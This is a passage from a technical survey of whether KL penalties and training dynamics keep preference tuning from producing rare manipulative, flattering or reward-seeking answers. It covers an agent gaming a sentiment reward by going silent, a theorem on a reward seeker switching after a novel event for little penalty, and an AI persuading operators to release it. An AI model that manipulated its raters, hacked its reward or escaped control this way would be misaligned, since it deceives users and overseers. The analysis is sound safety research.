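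The objective matters as well. Matrenok and colleagues study tuning that gives credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds, with the usual KL penalty. The exact solution is still a tilted policy, but its penalty weight varies by prompt:

effective β = β / ( k × (1 − p*)^(k−1) )

where p* is the success rate after tuning. When success stays rare, the effective weight is close to β/k. Take β = 0.5, a reward of 1 for success and a reference model that succeeds once in a million attempts. The usual objective aims at about 7 successes in a million. With k = 8, the formula gives about 5 percent. Someone who knew only β would have greatly underestimated how far this objective pushes, and the same would be true if "success" meant persuading a rater. Training would still have to find a first success to learn from.

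### Small shifts at many tokens

Token-by-token comparisons suggest that tuning changes a model little. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a finding that KL divergence between base and trained models is near zero at most token positions. It concludes from this that reinforcement learning only sharpens choices the base model would already consider.

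Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much those few changes matter. They took a base model with 4 billion parameters and a version trained by reinforcement learning, and gave both models 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4 percent of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

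The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word alone recovered 35 percent of the gain. Each token borrowed from the trained model also affects everything the base model writes afterward. With the substitutions, the base model's average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

These changes did more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which sharpens the model's distribution toward likely texts without using a reward, and found no consistent gain on the AIME. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, likewise found that rewarding correct answers worked better than sharpening, most clearly on hard problems. Reward can therefore promote minority answers, as it would have to do to promote rare influencing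 answers.

Small shifts at each token add up over a whole answer, which is an obvious objection to any argument from limited movement. The KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the texts that the tuned model writes. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10-token answer can move 0.1 nats and a 1,000-token answer 10 nats. If all of that movement went into making a one-in-a-million kind of answer more likely, 0.1 nats would raise its probability to about 1 percent and 10 nats would raise it to about 76 percent.

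A strategy can be rare under the reference model even when each choice in it is common. Suppose a strategy needs 20 particular token choices in a 1,000-token answer, and the reference model makes each one half the time. The full combination then has a probability of about one in a million. Tuning could make it nearly certain by raising the probability of those 20 tokens, 2 percent of the answer, from 50 percent to almost 100 percent, for a total KL divergence of 13.9 nats. The review's inference from tokens to complete answers therefore doesn't hold in general.

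This objection refutes the claim that a small divergence per token makes long answers safe. It does less damage to the argument from effective support, because something still has to push all 20 choices in the right direction. The training algorithm gets no signal until it samples the full combination if nothing less earns a reward, but it can build the strategy gradually if partial versions also sway the rater a little.

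### Which influencing answers are within reach

Light preference tuning can easily produce flattery, false confidence, agreement with a user's mistake and the standard techniques of advertising and political persuasion. Human text is full of these, so a pretrained model is likely to produce them often enough for training to reinforce them. If one answer in 20 flatters the rater, making flattery nearly universal requires a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the pretrained model. Oracle arguments that require only this kind of influence don't need the optimal-policy assumption, provided that raters reward such influence and the KL penalty isn't too strong.

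Armstrong and O'Rorke's answer *e* leads people to release the oracle. If it has to be a long and original strategy suited to one set of operators, it may well stay outside the model's effective support. A maximizer would give it anyway, but preference tuning has to encounter it, or something that leads toward it, among perhaps tens of thousands or millions of samples. Even if training did sample it, standard RLHF would not make it more likely unless the reward model scored it highly.

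However, novelty alone does little to keep a strategy out of reach of limited optimization. A strategy that combines flattery, selective evidence and a false deadline may be new as a whole even though every part is familiar. Each part could raise the score separately, as in the example of the three unusual choices. The strategies most likely to stay out of reach are those whose parts leave the score unchanged, or lower it, until the whole plan is in place.

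The strongest reason to doubt these limits is that learning generalizes across prompts. The cost formula and the sampling estimates treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a model flatters people in 5 percent of its comments on essays but in only one in a million of its answers about medicine. Training may never sample flattery in a medical answer, but reinforcing it in comments on essays could make it common in both.

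The opening word in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a simple case of transfer. All 1,920 solutions with substituted tokens began with "Alright", though the model had not trained on those competition problems, so training had taught it a habit rather than a set of separate answers. Qu cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned to combine known functions and then transferred this ability to new settings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that training on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities, but cautions that this doesn't imply general reasoning in every domain.

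Generalization can spread a common behavior to prompts where it used to be rare. It could also produce new answers if the model learns a procedure, such as working out what a particular reader wants to hear. The procedure might often succeed on ordinary training prompts, which would make it easy to reinforce, but produce a manipulation nobody has seen when the reader is unusual. Counting how often the reference model produces that manipulation would miss the risk, which depends on how often the model uses the procedure.

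The KL penalty does little to limit how far a model moves on new kinds of questions, because developers measure it on training prompts. A model can stay within a few nats of its reference on all of those prompts and still move much further on a kind of question that training never included.

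## When the reference model is an imperfect imitator

The reference model that anchors the KL penalty only predicts what people would write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that a model can stay close to such a predictor and still do things that the people the predictor imitates would never do. They call those people's behavior the trusted policy, where "trusted" means only that these people avoid the particular outcomes developers are worried about.

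### Why closeness doesn't carry over

Their first result takes two lines. Suppose trusted people never give a certain answer, the reference model gives it 1 percent of the time, and tuning changes nothing. Then:

KL(trusted ‖ reference) = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, and KL(tuned ‖ reference) = 0

KL(tuned ‖ trusted) = infinity

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a tuned model can be close to a reference model that is close to trusted people, yet be far from those people. This can happen even when every probability is above zero. If trusted people gave the answer once in a billion times, the reference model gave it 1 percent of the time, and tuning raised that to 50 percent, the tuned model would be 1.6 nats from the reference model and 9.7 nats from the people.

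Pretraining makes only the first of these divergences small. The pretraining loss is high when the model gives low probability to text that people write, but it hardly rises when the model spreads a little probability over text that nobody would write.

### Paying once to switch

The counterexample shows that the problem can occur, and Cohen and colleagues then give a reason to expect it in unfamiliar situations. Their argument uses an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which gives every program that might describe how people act a starting weight of 2^(−length), which is larger for shorter programs. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data on people's actions come in, and its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

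A much smaller mixture shows why such a predictor is easy to redirect. Suppose an imitator is 99.9 percent confident that a person leaves each message unanswered 10 percent of the time, independently. It gives the remaining 0.1 percent to the hypothesis that the person has stopped replying for good. A tuned policy that never replies then has these total KL divergences:

| Unanswered messages in a row | Nats from this imitator | Nats from an imitator without the second hypothesis |
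|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 230 |

After a few silences, the first imitator assigns high probability to more of them, so further silence adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. The total never exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

The main theorem applies the same reasoning to a policy that seeks reward:

1. Take an event E that has never happened and has a short description. One of the paper's examples is an action that will probably send an email to the White House.
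2. For every program that models people, another program makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions of a near-optimal reward seeker.
3. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe E, the reward function and a number that fixes how high the policy must score, plus a constant amount of code for the search. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
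4. The two programs agree on everything before E, so no amount of earlier data about people can change the ratio of their weights.
5. Once E happens, the imitator gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward seeker gives it.

From that point on, the reward seeker's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long the episode lasts. (The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.) An optimizer that doesn't need to act early can imitate people until E happens and save its whole KL budget for switching to reward seeking.

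More training data helps very little. As experience accumulates, the simplest events stop being new, so E needs a longer description. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

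The theorem alone doesn't show that the reward seeker does harm. To reach that conclusion, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent can get near-maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of its own reward, and that it is clever enough to see this. The size of Δ also matters. A budget of 10 nats allows about 14 bits of program, and 20 nats allows about 29. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small but don't give its value, and 14 bits is very little for encoding a search procedure, a reward function and an event. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a tight budget would be enough for the switch, although the number of nats actually needed could be lower than the bound.

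Replacing KL divergence with another measure, such as total variation distance, could make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.01, an optimizer could take a disastrous action about 1 percent of the time, even if the reference model were a perfect copy of people who never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference model. The weakness they identify in KL limits comes from using a Bayesian imitator as the reference.

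### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model with no preference tuning. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent wrote the teacher's side. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model. The agent was a small trained layer that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities.

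They first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, but couldn't find a good value. A small penalty stopped having any effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that strategy kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy with a KL budget for the whole episode, and gradually raised it during training to 10 or 20 nats.

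With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges, and so more rewards, into the episode. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used nearly all of it to move toward silence. In both cases, most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, as in the small mixture above.

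GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the untuned reference model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent. It judged the 10-nat agent's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3 percent.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure their theorem describes. The theorem concerns policies that are simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction. The silence seen in their experiment is simple for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the argument. It does support the claim that an optimizer can redirect an imitator toward simple behavior for a small penalty, most of it incurred once.

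They also didn't measure how far the agent had moved from real people. They reason that 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 certain, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Their reasoning is plausible, but Mixtral may have trained on damaged transcripts with many empty turns, in which case silence would be a fair prediction of its data. As in the oracle arguments, the teacher's reward depended on how its listener reacted, but the agent didn't learn to persuade anyone.

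### Real models and ideal predictors

One objection is that language models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, though researchers disagree about how good the comparison is. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a framework in which a predictor trained across many tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian mixture. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) objects that Solomonoff induction describes ideal prediction only after training, and so misses a significant part of how language models work. But its alternative is also Bayesian, with an added layer of uncertainty about which distribution the sequences come from, so it gives no obvious reason to expect more confidence in new situations.

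Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it should worry anyone building increasingly careful and open-minded predictors. This is a reasonable warning about the direction of progress, but we can't use it to estimate how much probability an existing model gives a reward-seeking continuation. That probability might be much lower than 2^(−Δ), or much higher.

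The two parts of the argument depend on the idealization to different degrees. The counterexample needs no Bayesian assumptions, so a small divergence from a language model does not guarantee a small divergence from the people it learned from. The low-divergence switch to near-optimal reward seeking requires a predictor whose hypotheses include every program. Training must also sample the switch. It did so with silence, but it might never sample a complicated plan that begins after a new event.

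### Total budgets and prices per nat

Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers consider the total KL divergence of an episode rather than the average per token. To test this, they doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average per token. Despite this lower average, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The agent had used the divergence needed for the switch near the start, so a longer episode gave it more time to benefit.

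However, the usual penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence instead of limiting the total, so a switch must raise the reward enough to offset the penalty. Suppose a switch adds 20 nats and β is 0.1, making the penalty 2. If the episode is a single answer and switching raises its score by 1, the tilted policy switches only about once in 22,000 answers. If switching instead adds 0.1 to the score of each of 30 replies, the total gain is 3 and the tilted policy switches more than 99.99 percent of the time. The argument is therefore weakest for standard RLHF, which scores a single answer, and strongest for long agentic tasks where rewards add up.

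A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly works from sentence to sentence, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The exact penalty covers the whole text, including any plan in it. But if the reference model is likely to continue a plan once it has begun, only the plan's opening adds much to the penalty.

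The software may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually give the reward at the end of an answer and spread the KL penalty across its tokens. This still applies the full penalty if training counts the later penalties when it adjusts the earlier tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that common token-level losses don't do this. Such a loss doesn't penalize a first silent reply for the unusual replies that follow, but it also doesn't reward that reply for lowering the penalty on later silence. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes a worse case, in which developers add the simplest estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. The gradient of that estimate averages zero, so on average it doesn't pull the model back toward the reference.

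### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person it imitates. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses with at least as much weight, itself included. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. When the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

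Taking the minimum fixes the problem in the counterexample. If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, and therefore

KL(tuned ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(tuned ‖ trusted)

Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then within 10 nats of the trusted person. An action the person would never take has zero probability under the imitator, so no finite budget allows it. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true description, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

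Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million descriptions of the human agent. The leading descriptions gave one recommendation probabilities from 11 to 44 percent, so the imitator used the lowest. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

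They also prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime, so requests become rarer but may never stop. Their bound on this sum is very loose. For the travel agency, it is above 10⁴⁴, though the sum couldn't have exceeded 32,768 even if the imitator had asked at every step.

The guarantee also requires the hypotheses to include the true description, which is unlikely for a real person. Developers would have to choose α without knowing the true description's starting weight, and a smaller α is safer but leads to more requests for help. If the hypotheses disagree completely, every action gets zero probability, so the optimizer must be allowed to do nothing until a person responds.

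Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments that use it as a reference model. An ensemble of models might be a start, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that developers can run now. It draws an answer from one of k models at random and tends to reject the answer if some of the models give it a much lower probability than the others. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. The method gives less protection if all the models learned the same mistake from similar training text.

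### What pessimism rules out

A cure for malaria might require steps that no human researcher would take, so a system limited to what people might do could miss it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman intelligence. They aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic. An optimizer can still do somewhat better than people within this limit by choosing, at every step, the best of many actions that a person might take.

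Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to keep more of the optimizer's ability. Their agent maximizes expected reward at almost all times, but its beliefs allow for a huge loss, −L, that never occurs. In a new kind of situation it can't rule out this loss, so its expected reward falls and a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the optimizer will never be the first to cause a given event if L is large enough, although each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. Their agent isn't computable either, and it avoids good new events along with bad ones, including anything good that its mentors can't achieve.

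## Limits that come from the training process

Training may stop well short of the tilted policy. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a reward model a strong preference for a marked kind of answer whenever a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the tuned policy, or 17 to 23 percent as much. According to the paper, this drop is consistent with a KL penalty. But even without a penalty, training can fall short of what the reward favors.

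### Rare answers need many steps

Take REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method described earlier, and a model that stores one adjustable number θ for each answer and gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(θ). On average, one update changes θ(y) by

step size × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The factor π(y) appears because training reinforces an answer only when the model gives it. A rare answer therefore gains slowly, however well it scores. Suppose the model has one influencing answer and one honest answer that scores 1 point lower, the step size is 0.1 and there is no penalty:

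| Starting probability of the influencing answer | Nats to reach 50% | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.8 | about 125 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | about 540 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | about 5 million |

Unlike the KL divergence, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the answer's rarity, so an answer that a KL budget would easily allow can take more steps than any developer would pay for. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result by Mei and colleagues with the same pattern. Training can stay near an inferior answer for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best answer's starting probability and its reward advantage.

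In a real network, generalization from common answers can make this faster.

### When sampled answers score about the same

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related limit for neural networks. For rewards between −1 and 1, the size of the average gradient for a prompt is at most

6 × answer length × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

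where γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. If nearly all the answers that the model gives to a prompt score about the same, training hardly changes its behavior on that prompt, even if a much better answer exists. PPO has the same problem. So does Adam, the usual optimizer, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which such prompts still count for almost nothing.

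If an influencing answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing and scores 1 point higher than the others, the standard deviation of the reward is only 0.001. The same limit means that tuning with a better reward model may not remove flattery from a model that already flatters the user in almost every answer, because its answers all score about the same.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts where the rewards barely varied and were far from the best possible. Reinforcement learning had little effect on these prompts. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and rewarding variety didn't solve the problem, but a short round of supervised fine-tuning did, because its gradient doesn't vanish in the same way. On some datasets,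 fine-tuning on 1 percent of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

A few examples in the fine-tuning data can allow later reinforcement learning to find an answer it would otherwise have missed. If the data include some skilled persuasion, for instance, reinforcement learning can amplify that strategy.

Some newer algorithms also weaken the limit. GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. With that division, even small differences in reward produce full-sized updates, including differences that are only noise in the reward model. A group whose answers all score exactly the same provides no learning signal, and the training recipe in *Magistral* (2025) discards such groups.

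### Clipping

PPO makes several updates on each batch of sampled answers. For each answer, it computes the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the benefit of pushing that ratio outside a set range. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a setup with no KL penalty, a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28, and 16 updates per batch.

The ratio returns to 1 with every new batch, so clipping limits how fast the probabilities change but not how far they can move in total. If an answer's probability could rise by at most 28 percent per batch, it would take 54 batches to go from one in a million to one half. Most implementations clip each token separately, which lets an answer's probability change much faster. If each token in a twenty-token answer becomes 28 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 139 times as likely.

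Even the limit for one batch can be exceeded, because clipping doesn't pull a ratio back once it is out of range, and updates from other answers can push it further. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Engstrom and colleagues in which PPO exceeded its nominal limits.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that when many policies solve a new task, on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. On-policy training learns from answers the current model has just given, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning learns from a fixed set of examples.

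In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. It improved performance on the new tasks and left older abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but lost much more of the older abilities.

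To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods moved the model less for the same gain in accuracy, whether or not they also made wrong answers less likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, not the KL penalty, and found that supervised fine-tuning forgets much less if the model regenerates the training answers every epoch. Direct preference optimization usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it may not have this protection. SimPO, a closely related method, was one of the methods that moved the model further.

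Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for rewards of 0 and 1. Under certain conditions on the set of possible policies, on-policy training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among all those that always succeed. Suppose the starting model gives a successful honest answer 20 percent of the time and an equally successful influencing answer 0.2 percent of the time. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the same ratio between them, so it gives the influencing answer about 1 percent of the time. But if only the influencing answer succeeds, the closest such policy gives it every time. RL's Razor prevents movement that brings no reward, so it gives little protection if the reward model scores influencing answers highest. Learned reward models also rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so there may be only one top answer.

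The proof treats training as repeatedly selecting successful answers and fitting the model to them. Plain gradient ascent behaves differently, even in the one-number-per-answer model. If two correct answers start at 20 and 10 percent and one wrong answer starts at 70 percent, the closest perfect policy would give the correct answers 67 and 33 percent. By the time gradient ascent gets 99 percent right, it gives them about 92.5 and 6.5 percent, because the more common answer gets more reinforcement. If a rare influencing answer only tied with a common honest one on reward, this would make the influencing answer even rarer. For the same reason, training without a penalty can lose good answers for no gain in reward. As Dymetman points out, the objective does not depend on the starting model when β is zero, so any closeness to that model has to come from the way training proceeds.

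A result from Shenfeld and colleagues bears on the earlier worry that developers measure KL divergence only on training prompts. They found that divergence on the new task predicted how much performance a model lost on other tasks, explaining about 71 percent of the variation among their language models. This is some evidence that a model that changes little on the training prompts also changes little on others. But they measured average benchmark scores, which could stay the same while a rare behavior became common. They also say that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

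### Longer training

The trained model's closeness to its starting point may be temporary. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, reasoning models behave much like a linear approximation around their starting weights, and their internal features change little. In this "lazy" regime, training mostly improves performance on problems the model already handles well.

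Their smaller experiments used an image classifier that had seen some classes far more often than others. The more uneven this initial training was, the longer the classifier took to master the rare classes through reinforcement learning. When training concentrated on the rare classes, the model eventually learned them, but it then began to forget the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that prolonged training can take a model out of the lazy regime. By analogy, preference tuning would first amplify familiar kinds of flattery and persuasion. It would produce unfamiliar kinds only if it continued long enough on prompts where the familiar ones scored badly.

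Nguyen and colleagues also connect the lazy regime to reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same sparsity but traced it to rounding. When they stored the weights at higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. A large number of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence that training is limited.

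### Recipes without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe, omits it because a model's distribution can move far from its starting point as the model learns long chains of reasoning. *Magistral* omits it because the policy "diverges substantially regardless", so the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model is hard to justify.

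These recipes mostly reward answers that a program can check. *DAPO* contrasts them with RLHF, which aims to change behavior without moving too far from the initial model. Mittal and colleagues write that the penalty has attracted the most interest where nobody can verify the reward and models may exploit it.

The division isn't strict. Huang and colleagues list the open model Olmo 3 among those trained without a penalty, though its reinforcement learning included scores for general answer quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that KL divergence from the reference model grew gradually as these scores improved. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an RLHF method with no KL penalty in the policy's objective. The method adjusts the reward to allow for errors in the reward model, and uses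 KL divergence only to measure drift and set the size of that adjustment.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, used PPO and a learned reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter chat model on 179,000 examples, with and without a fixed KL penalty. With the penalty, the divergence and the reward both leveled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly while the divergence shot up and the output degenerated. On-policy training did not keep the unconstrained model near its starting point, which suggests that RL's Razor depends on stopping in time or on having a reward that is hard to exploit.

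In a third version, the original model lightly corrected each answer, and training pulled the policy toward the corrected text. Reward and divergence rose together throughout the run. This constraint applies only when the correction scores higher than the uncorrected answer, so it would not restrain an influencing answer that the reward model scored above its correction.

### Resetting the reference model

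Developers who keep the penalty can still let the model move further by replacing the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. According to Huang and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 also reset the reference model periodically, and the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 measured movement from the current policy.

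The limit on how far training can shift a policy applies afresh each time the trained model becomes the new starting point. Best-of-10 sampling can make an answer at most 10 times as likely. If developers train a model to reproduce the best-of-10 distribution, then repeat the process twice, each time starting from the newly trained model, an answer can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was originally. If the model reproduces each distribution perfectly, the result is the same as best-of-1,000 sampling from the original model. A top-scoring answer with an initial probability of one in a million reaches about 0.1 percent after three rounds and 63 percent after six.

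KL budgets add up even less intuitively. If a round allows 2 nats and training uses all of them on a one-in-a-million answer, the answer's probability rises to 18 percent. After a reset, raising it from 18 percent to near certainty takes only 1.7 nats, which fits within a second round of 2 nats. A single budget of 4 nats would have raised it to only 34 percent. The final policy is 13.8 nats from the original model, although neither round exceeded 2.

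Resetting helps training. As described earlier, k rounds of penalized tuning with resets have the same target policy as one round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also tested a schedule that kept the original reference model and lowered β each round to match the resets. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resetting. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was still accurate in the previous round.

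### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues identify another reason for resets. A penalty weak enough to permit a large improvement may act too late to prevent the loss of the best answer during training. They measure this loss by coverage, the average number of samples needed to get a best-scoring answer, so higher coverage is worse. Their theorem assumes a single prompt, the one-number-per-answer model, exact gradients and a fixed step size of at most 0.2.

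Suppose developers want a policy whose average reward is within 0.0001 of the maximum. In the theorem's example, the best answer scores 1 and has an initial probability of 1/6. A second answer scores 0.9997 and has an initial probability of 1/3. Another 10,000 answers score 0 and share the remaining probability of 1/2.

1. To get within 0.0001 of the maximum and stay there, β must be no more than about 0.0002.
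2. Early in training, the model moves probability away from the worthless answers. The second answer gains fastest because it started out more common.
3. The average reward rises toward 0.9997, and the best answer's probability falls below one in 10 billion.
4. The penalty now favors the best answer, but even a billionfold fall in probability adds only about 0.004 to its effective reward. The update also includes the factor π(y), which is now tiny.
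5. Recovery takes more than 50 billion steps.

Best-of-25 sampling from the original model would have returned the best answer 99 percent of the time. The tilted policy, which is the training target, would give it at least two thirds of the time, so in this example the target is a very poor predictor of how the model behaves during training.

Suppose the highest-reward answer is honest and the second-highest flatters the user. A maximizer would give the honest answer, but training would produce a model that almost always flatters, because flattery started out more common and scored nearly as well. The model loses only 0.0003 in reward, although the difference to the user could be large. If flattery instead scored slightly higher and honesty started out more common, the same process would suppress the flattering answer.

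The theorem's guarantee is weak when developers need less precision. For a shortfall of 0.001, it ensures only that the best answer's probability falls below about 1 in 390. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger reward gap, in which the best answer scored 1 and the second 0.8. The best answer started with a probability of 1/16. With a fixed reference model, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With a much stronger penalty and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911. They expect coverage collapse to occur in practice, but their demonstration uses this small model, not a language model.

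They prove that resets avoid the collapse if each round gets close enough to its own tilted policy. For most prompts, the model then always gives the best answers at least half as often as it did at the start. Their full guarantees for training assume that the network's features stay fixed and that the reward is a linear function of those features. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the best answers' rarity, but their bounds on the total number of samples and steps still grow in proportion to the rarity itself. Resets therefore help training reach whatever scores highest, including an influencing answer, as long as the original model gives it reasonably often.

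### How permanent the limits are

Developers choose most of these limits when they set β, the clipping range, the number of steps and the timing of resets. Each of the recipes above loosens at least one of these settings. The firmest limit is that on-policy training can't directly reinforce an answer the model never gives, but supervised fine-tuning or distillation can supply that answer. The limits on optimization therefore depend on the training recipe and aren't fixed for preference tuning in general.

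Developers have a practical reason to limit preference tuning, since optimizing too hard against a learned reward model eventually makes answers worse. That reason weakens as reward models improve. It also doesn't apply to answers that influence people and fool the developers' quality checks, because those answers would look like progress. Measuring how far an assistant has moved requires its divergence from the original pretrained model, and adding up the figures for separate rounds of tuning doesn't give that.

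## How answer quality changes as optimization gets stronger

Finding out how much optimization is too much requires optimizing past the point where answers stop improving and measuring their quality along the way. Human judges would have to make an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. Its score served as the gold reward, and smaller reward models trained on its labels supplied the proxy reward.

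### The founding measurement

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

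As optimization increased, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n sampling chose with a small proxy:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
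| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
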